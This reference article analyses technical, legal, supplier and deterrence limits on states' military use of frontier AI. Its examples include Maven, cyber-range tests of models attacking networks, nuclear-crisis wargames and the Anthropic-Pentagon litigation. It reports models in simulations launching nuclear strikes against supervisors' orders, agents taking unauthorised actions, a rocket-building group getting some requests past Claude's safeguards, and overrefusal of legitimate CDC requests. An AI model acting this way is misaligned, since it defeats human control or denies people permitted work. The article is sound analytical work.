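# Constraints on the military deployment of frontier AI by states

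## What military deployment means and what can hold it back

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, or a product built on one. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. In late 2024 the US military connected Claude to its main targeting software, and in 2026 it used the two together in a war with Iran. Other states have done less, or have disclosed little about what they have done. Some lack the engineers or the money. Others face legal limits, suppliers' terms or dependence on foreign companies, or worry about how a rival would respond.

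Military deployment means use in real operations or in standing military service, such as the use of AI in the strikes on Iran. Research, funding, purchases and trials do not count as deployment. For example, the $250 million that a 2025 US budget law set aside for AI at a Cyber Command centre is funding, and an army exercise with targeting software is a trial.

### Weapons, decision support and cyber operations

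An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states still disagree over the wording of the definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats AI as optional and includes mines and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons, however sophisticated their software, whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already chosen. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons, with the major exception of mines. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now expanding the range of targets and settings.

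Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a human decision-maker. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, place autonomous weapons and decision support in a targeting cycle of four phases. Commanders set goals, staff identify targets and the means to attack them, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision support can be used in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting the overall goals is still more aspiration than fact.

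The best-described example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An operator picks a target, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the outcome on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

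An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

Cyber operations are attempts to break into, spy on, disrupt or defend computer networks. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* list them as a military use of AI separate from weapons and decision support, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to them. A language model can write code, and code may be the whole weapon in a cyber operation, so a frontier model can be useful without a vehicle or warhead. There is much less public evidence of how states use AI in cyber operations than in targeting. Even RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, discusses AI in US cyber defence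 mainly in terms of its potential.

### Why drones run small models

Frontier models run on racks of processors in data centres. A drone carries only a small computer and a battery, so it could use a large model only over a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Blanchard and Bruun say one reason militaries want autonomous weapons is that they can operate without a constant link. The software that recognises targets therefore has to run on board, and the task is narrow enough to allow this. CSIS contrasts image-recognition models, which developers often train on specialised data for one job, with language models trained on web text, books and code.

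According to an Anthropic threat report, a weapons cell in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of software engineers to write, research and review the guidance code for a rocket. PJ Media's *America Built the AI Engine. Our Enemies Are Using It Against Us* (2026), a partisan article, quotes the report at length. The cell used Claude only in development, and the rocket itself carried a flight computer of the class found in a phone. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon.

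State forces, too, use frontier models mainly in headquarters. In Maven, the models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind either number. Cheaper and smaller hardware could change where each kind of model is used. For now, a constraint on frontier models, such as a supplier's refusal, greatly affects planning staff but has almost no effect on a drone's recognition software.

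### In, on and out of the loop

Officials describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of detecting, choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for US legislators, gives the Pentagon's definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes guided missiles that home in on a chosen target by themselves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further human intervention once activated.

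These labels describe how a machine is used, so switching modes can change a machine's label. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires without waiting for the operator's decision. Some specialists would drop these terms. An essay in War on the Rocks, a US defence journal, calls them confusing because they falsely imply continuous human oversight.

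Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, but how much that human does can vary. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, RTÉ reported. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, each supposedly reviewed by an officer. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become a formality, because people tend to trust what a machine tells them. This tendency, called automation bias, is well known, but it is unclear how much it affected reviews in Iran because the Pentagon has not shown how long they took or how often officers rejected a target.

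### Which states use what

The United States has the fullest public record. It used Maven with Claude in Iran and, according to press reports collected in Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026), used Claude again in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. US defence staff can also use Gemini and xAI's Grok for office work. Israel's best-known tools are narrower, above all Lavender, a program that identified people as targets in Gaza. Russia and Ukraine put image recognition and navigation software on drones, mostly small dedicated models. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes. RUSI counts China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the states where AI has become integral to modernising targeting, but does not specify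 the models. Lebanon24's *من غزة إلى أوكرانيا وإيران*, an October 2026 survey in Arabic, cautions that China's advanced research programmes do not prove use in the field. It also reports that Britain, France and South Korea are building AI into their forces. Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, reports that Russia uses American AI products for drones and cyberattack tools. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) relays Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked user tried to target US naval forces with Claude, which is weaker evidence than a deployment by Iran's armed forces would be.

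### What counts as a constraint

A constraint is a factor without which, all else being equal, the state would have deployed the system sooner, more widely or with fewer limits. If a government with no drones, programmers or enemies declares on moral grounds that it will never field autonomous weapons, the declaration may be sincere, but it is not yet a constraint, because the government would not have fielded them anyway.

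Four conditions look alike from outside, because in each of them the weapon stays in its box or the software stays switched off.

A state is unable to deploy an AI system when it lacks the system itself or the money, skills, data and organisation to make it work. It may be able to use a system in one place but not in another. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute IFRI, quoted in Malay Mail's *Killer algorithms?* (2026), thinks Israel's Lavender system worked in Gaza because it covered a very limited area where Israel's mass surveillance could supply it with data. She doubts that Israel has anything similar in Iran.

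A state or one of its officers is forbidden to use a system when a law, an order or a contract rules out that use. People can also misunderstand the rules. In 2021 a US colonel responsible for requirements in counter-drone defence said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong" because no such requirement existed. The War on the Rocks essay argues that such myths hold back autonomy in US weapons. If that is right, an imaginary rule passes the counterfactual test as well as a real one would, and the remedy is a memo clarifying the policy rather than a change in the law.

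A state is unwilling when it is able and permitted to use an AI system but judges the use wrong or not worth the risk. Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the French army's AI agency, said that no military decision-maker would accept an AI without trust in it and control over it, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a commander is responsible for what the system does.

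A deterred state wants to act but holds back because of how others would respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes deterrence as convincing a possible attacker that the harm to itself will outweigh the benefit. One way to tell whether a state is deterred or simply unwilling is to see whether it acts once its rival can no longer retaliate.

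Such clean changes are rare, and secrecy hides many of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Even when an attack is public, the available information does not always show how far humans took part in it, as Anews observes. Restraint is also hard to identify because its result is that something does not happen. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels on deterrence, which "succeeds when nothing happens". But a state may also lack a weapon because it never wanted it or could not get it to work.

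The best evidence comes from cases in which one factor changed and the others stayed roughly constant. In the United States, more than one factor changed. The current administration's strategy aims to remove barriers to military AI, and its predecessors were more cautious, according to an expert whom Euronews interviewed. The models also improved a great deal over the same years, so the change of policy cannot fully explain why deployment sped up.

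### A simple decision rule

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. No defence ministry is known to use it.

value = qB − (1 − q)F − C − S

Here q is the chance that the system works as intended, B the benefit if it does, F the loss if it fails, C the cost of acquiring and integrating it, and S the legal, political and retaliatory harm to the state from using it. The state deploys the system if the value is above zero. In the table, B is always 100 and C is always 20.

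| Case | q | F | S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable system | 0.90 | 400 | 15 | +15 |
| Slightly less reliable system | 0.85 | 400 | 15 | −10 |
| Less reliable, with S removed | 0.85 | 400 | 0 | +5 |
| Less reliable, but human review halves the cost of failure | 0.85 | 200 | 15 | +20 |
| Unreliable, with a high S | 0.80 | 400 | 60 | −80 |
| High S, with reliability improved | 0.90 | 400 | 60 | −30 |
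| Unreliable, with S removed | 0.80 | 400 | 0 | −20 |
| Reliability improved and S removed | 0.90 | 400 | 0 | +30 |

When failure loses four times as much value as success gains, small differences in reliability determine the decision. Each percentage point of reliability, q, adds five points of value, and with S at 15 the decision changes at q = 0.87. Two states with the same ethics and nearly the same technology could therefore reach opposite decisions.

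The term q covers the whole chain, not just the accuracy of the model. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, lost communications, coding mistakes and enemy cyberattack among the causes of failure. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that the most likely cause was an intelligence map that still showed the building as part of a military base. A perfect image recogniser would not have corrected that map, and it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike.

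Human review helps explain why decision support has spread faster than weapons that attack on their own. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. That accuracy would be far too low for an autonomous weapon under the numbers above, but it can be tolerable in software whose mistakes an analyst catches. How much review lowers F depends on how carefully analysts check the output. If they approve whatever appears on the screen, F returns to its old level while the ministry keeps using the lower figure.

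The last four rows show where the counterfactual test can fail. Low reliability and serious political repercussions are each enough to stop deployment, so removing only one changes nothing, and a strict reading of the test would conclude that neither is a constraint. It makes sense to test the two together in such cases. This overlap also means that a norm or treaty can appear to have no effect for years and begin to constrain deployment only once the technology becomes more reliable.

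The four conditions do not fit the rule equally well. Inability appears as a low q or a C beyond the state's means, and deterrence as the retaliatory part of S. Unwillingness may come from a small B, or from leaders who give civilian deaths heavy weight in F. Prohibition fits worst because, although some governments treat a legal ban as one more disadvantage to weigh, others will not consider an illegal option however high B is.

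No one knows q in advance, either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Euronews that the sudden deployment of these tools had surprised her because most of the wider community did not think they were ready. The Pentagon evidently disagreed. A state acts on its own estimate of q, so an overconfident ministry will deploy a system that a better-informed one would have kept in trials.

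## Technical capacity and reliability

A government can get access to a frontier model through a contract or a download and still be unable to use it in war. Military use also requires data about the enemy, links to sensors and weapons, officers who know when to distrust the output, and some evidence of how often the model fails. States with the same access can therefore differ greatly in their ability to use the model militarily.

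### Adoption capacity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that two requirements affect how fast and how far a military innovation spreads. Financial intensity is the money needed to buy or build the technology, and organisational capital is the ability of the armed forces to change how they recruit, train and operate so that they can use it. An expensive innovation that fits existing units should go to rich states. If an innovation is inexpensive but disrupts careers and routines, newcomers may adopt it before rich militaries with settled habits do.

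Horowitz said in a talk summarised by SMA (2020), a US defence seminar series, that organisational change is often the harder demand to meet. AI complicates the theory because it is not a single weapon. Horowitz's article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, which many different weapons and offices can use. The money and organisational change required therefore depend on the application. A chatbot for office work is cheap and changes little. Shrinking a targeting cell to about a hundredth of its former size, as a US Army corps did in exercises with Maven, changes who gets promoted, what they train for and who answers for a mistake. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects the first country to adopt AI to gain only a limited advantage in most applications, because so many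 companies and states are working on the same technology.

Horowitz later worked on the problem at the Pentagon, and in early 2024 he said that its efforts to improve adoption capacity were starting to produce results, although GovExec (2024) reported that early uses were still mostly mundane. By the end of that year the US military had connected Claude to Maven. This was fast, but Maven already had data feeds, trained users and a history of exercises, which had taken slow organisational work to build up.

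*Engines of power* argues that general-purpose technologies change militaries late, through many innovations at once and through indirect gains in productivity. The advantage then goes to armed forces connected to a strong industrial base in the technology. The competing account, based on how well one innovation fits one military's budget and culture, explains narrower technologies better.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a state with flexible forces but no frontier AI company. Under Horowitz's theory, such a state can adopt AI quickly, while *Engines of power* implies that it would fall behind. So far each account fits a different kind of AI. Ukraine has moved quickly with small, dedicated drone models. The best-documented use of frontier models in combat is by the United States, where the companies that make them are based. This is weak evidence, since the United States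 also has the largest defence budget and would come first under either account.

### Where the bottlenecks lie

The obstacles depend on what the AI is for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* uses autonomous drones as its case study and draws on interviews with experts in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and academia. Drones are a demanding case because everything has to work on a small machine near the enemy. Headquarters software has plenty of computing power but depends on many older systems, and a cyber operation needs almost no equipment of its own.

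| | Targeting software in a headquarters | Drone that attacks by itself | Cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh imagery, maps and intelligence | Pictures of targets as its own camera will see them | Details of the target network, some of which the model can collect |
| Computing | Data centre | Small computer on board | Data centre |
| Communications | Links to sensors and firing units | Has to work when the enemy jams the link | A way into the target network |
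| Integration | Many databases and weapons of different ages | One airframe and its warhead | Very little |
| Testing | Comparison with objects of known identity | Field trials in varied weather and terrain, with decoys | Repeated runs on a simulated network |
| Staff | Analysts who can spot a wrong recommendation | Operators and technicians near the front | A few specialists who can judge side effects |

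Data from one war are hard to reuse in another. A detector trained on tanks in a desert may miss tanks under nets in snow, and Lavender may not work outside Gaza. A frontier model, by contrast, has broad general knowledge but lacks current information about where things are, so it relies on the military's own databases, including errors such as the outdated map of Minab.

Connecting old systems is slow even for the richest military. In 2022 the Pentagon published its Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which aims to link the sensors and forces of all the services so that commanders can gather information, interpret it and act faster. AI is meant to do much of the interpreting. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment and measure progress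 on the version that includes allies. It also asked for a way to share lessons. If the Pentagon still needed a way to measure progress three years later, its problem was at least partly organisational, and a more capable model would not have solved it.

Testing becomes more expensive as the required reliability rises. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system works at least 99 times in 100, testers need 299 independent trials without a failure, because a less reliable system would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time. An air force can run 299 simulated cases overnight, but flying 299 armed drones against realistic targets would take months and a lot of money, and an update to the recognition software could make some of the results obsolete.

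### Error rates

A detector that scores well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. If it detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other objects, it produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so only about 32 per cent of its alerts are correct.

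If a detector scanned 10,000 objects, of which 1,000 were real targets, and produced 950 true alerts and 180 false ones, 84 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Software that works this well against an armoured column could be dangerous in a city where very few vehicles are military, because a larger share of its alerts would be false.

A single accuracy figure does not show how many targets a system misses or how many false alarms it raises. Tech Brew's figure of about 60 per cent for Maven is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts. With 100 targets among 10,000 objects, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent of the objects correctly but find no targets. A commander needs the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common real targets are in the area.

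Human review can make such a detector usable. If analysts reject 90 per cent of the false alerts and keep 95 per cent of the true ones, about 90 true and 20 false alerts remain. But checking all 293 alerts would take about 24 hours of analyst time at five minutes each. A headquarters that adopted the software for speed would have to hire more analysts, accept delays or check less carefully.

Errors also add up over long tasks. This affects AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little or no human help. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). This assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the task. If the agent notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, the success rate rises to 99.75 per cent per step and about 98 per cent for the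 whole task.

How much unreliability limits the military use of AI depends heavily on whether a failed attempt can be repeated. Planning software can easily rerun a failed database search, but a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. Hacking falls in between, because a failed attempt to break into a computer may have no consequences or may set off an alarm.

### Network attacks on test ranges

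Cyber operations show what frontier models can do when hardware does not limit them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

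In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

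Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long task. If the 32 steps were equally difficult and allowed no retries, finishing 3 times in 10 would correspond to 96.3 per cent reliability per step, and 6 times in 10 to 98.4 per cent. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate. This sensitivity makes it hard for a defence ministry to predict when a system will become usable.

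Both ranges were easy targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the models for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route.

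Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems, automated protection on its computers, and a dedicated machine for administrators. The models started with network access but no login credentials. They were given the goal of recovering the stored, scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator, and no further instructions.

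Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. The simulation took five months to build.

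Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. At $168 each, these would cost only about $50,000 in model use, but the result would apply to this one network alone.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and no security team was watching. A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the test may also underestimate the models, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve performance.

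Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

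For a military, stealing an administrator's password is only part of an operation. The attackers must first get into the right network, then stay hidden until the chosen moment and cause the intended effect without the attack spreading to a hospital or an ally. The range did not test most of this. Even so, models have reduced the number of skilled people needed for the middle of an attack, which used to be one of the main limits on state hackers.

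The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers China the country best positioned to use AI against British infrastructure. This judgement concerns what China could do and does not identify an attack or a model. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI to exploit old, neglected weaknesses at a much larger scale rather than invent new forms of attack. If he is right, a state with ordinary hackers and a good model could seriously damage badly maintained networks.

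More capable agents also bring a different kind of unreliability. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents took actions their operators had not authorised. In response, NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, because detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. A cyber weapon that breaks into the wrong country's network could start a second conflict, which is worse than the missed opportunity of a failed attack, and this risk grows as the agent gets better at breaking in.

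### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested judgement as well as technical skill by having language models play national leaders in a crisis. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of fictional nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences.

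Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, some of them suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear moves were rare. Those models are now long out of date, but Xu and colleagues (2025), whose work Fujimoto and Benz also summarise, found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones. In these simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

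Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act.

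| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14 per cent in the last column represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser escalation into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear moves.

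For a military buyer, the most worrying result may be how much GPT-5.2's behaviour changed with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it was passive, lost to both rivals and used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six (17 per cent). In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches against the other models. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have considered it safe. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. The samples are also small.

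These games do not directly predict what would happen in a real crisis. The models were playing characters, and Payne's instructions gave one of the superpowers a leader who liked risk and had a reputation for unpredictability, so some of the recklessness may come from the assigned roles. The games also had a winner, which rewards aggression in a way that advising a real president would not. And in known military uses, such as Maven, a language model suggests courses of action and an officer decides.

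According to Payne's summary, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put language models and national security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis. Both groups knew that nobody would die, so that knowledge alone does not explain why the models were significantly more aggressive. The models were also very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These results are a reason to doubt that a model's advice would match an expert's, though they do not show how often a model would recommend escalation to a real staff.

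Leaving the decision to an officer reduces the danger without removing it. An officer who has ten minutes and three options on a screen will probably choose one of them. If the model tends to overlook concessions, the officer may never consider one. The games recorded what models chose as leaders, so they do not show which options models would omit when listing them for someone else.

### Restraint or delay

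Some failures can only delay deployment because they disappear as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which its successors solved every time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the test tasks take a human eight hours or more. Even so, a ministry that rejected a cyber agent as too weak at the start of 2026 would have had good reason to test again by December.

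It is less clear that more capable models will have better judgement. Xu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and in Payne's games GPT-5.2 was more dangerous when it played more effectively. False alarms also depend partly on the battlefield. Where targets are rare, many of the alarms from even a much better detector will be false, and an enemy who learns how the detector works will use decoys. These constraints could last for years, although better training, more sensors and more careful review might weaken them.

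Chinese scholars share Western researchers' concern that AI could escalate conflicts, according to a 2024 Lawfare article by Bresnick cited in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Their concern would count as a constraint if it had led the Chinese armed forces to withhold a working system or limit its use. Scholarly articles alone cannot establish that, since armed forces may ignore them or may have no system worth withholding.

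Commanders also have to compare an unreliable system with the alternative. The decision rule in the previous section set the value of holding back at zero, so the state did not use a system worth −10. If holding back were instead worth −30, for example because an incoming missile would get through, the state would do better to use the system, even though it is no more reliable than before.

Militaries accepted automatic fire in missile defence long before they considered it for attacks in cities, partly because a crew with seconds to react may have no workable human alternative. Jamming puts drone crews in a similar position. But a planning staff with a week to prepare a strike can do without a language model, so doubts about the model's reliability should carry more weight in that case.

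The US use of Maven fits this reasoning only in part. The Pentagon used Maven in Iran despite its weak results in the 2024 tests. Its accuracy may have improved by 2026, and matching its speed without it would have taken many more staff. But the United States chose to attack hundreds of targets a day. A slower campaign would have needed less automation, and relying on human staff would have looked like a better alternative.

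## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

Private companies own most frontier models, so a military that finds a model reliable enough still needs the company to sell it on acceptable terms. A supplier limit is a restriction that a model's maker places on its use. It may be a contract clause, a refusal trained into the model or a decision about who gets access.

A contract clause limits use of a model only if the customer follows it. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, cannot change or switch off an installed copy, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

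A model trained to refuse certain requests keeps that training even on a classified network that its maker cannot reach, but it can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

Companies can also restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later gave government partners access. Although a company can close an account on its own servers at any time, it cannot take back a copy of its model that runs inside the Pentagon.

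Unlike a legal ban, a supplier's ban applies to an army only if it buys from that supplier. The company can also drop the ban in a negotiation, and governments can use law to override the company. In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives the president powers to direct private industry for national defence.

### Google and Project Maven

The Maven targeting system began as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to search drone video with image-recognition software that was narrow by today's standards. Google was one of the contractors, and more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest to their chief executive. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes their demand that Google cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

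In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Maven grew into the Palantir system that the Pentagon used in Iran. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon AI awards (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

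Google's withdrawal may have delayed Maven but did not stop it. It also showed that staff can impose a limit that management did not want. Employees of OpenAI and Google also tried to influence the Anthropic dispute by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

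### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, allowing uses such as analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which press reports usually call fully autonomous weapons.

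In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

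In a new AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

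Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late that evening.

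Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because two statutes were involved. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active war than to the financial harm to one company.

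Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second by two to one. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the Trump administration urged the full court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

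### Why two statutes gave two results

Congress wrote both statutes to protect government computer systems from compromised suppliers, but it defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
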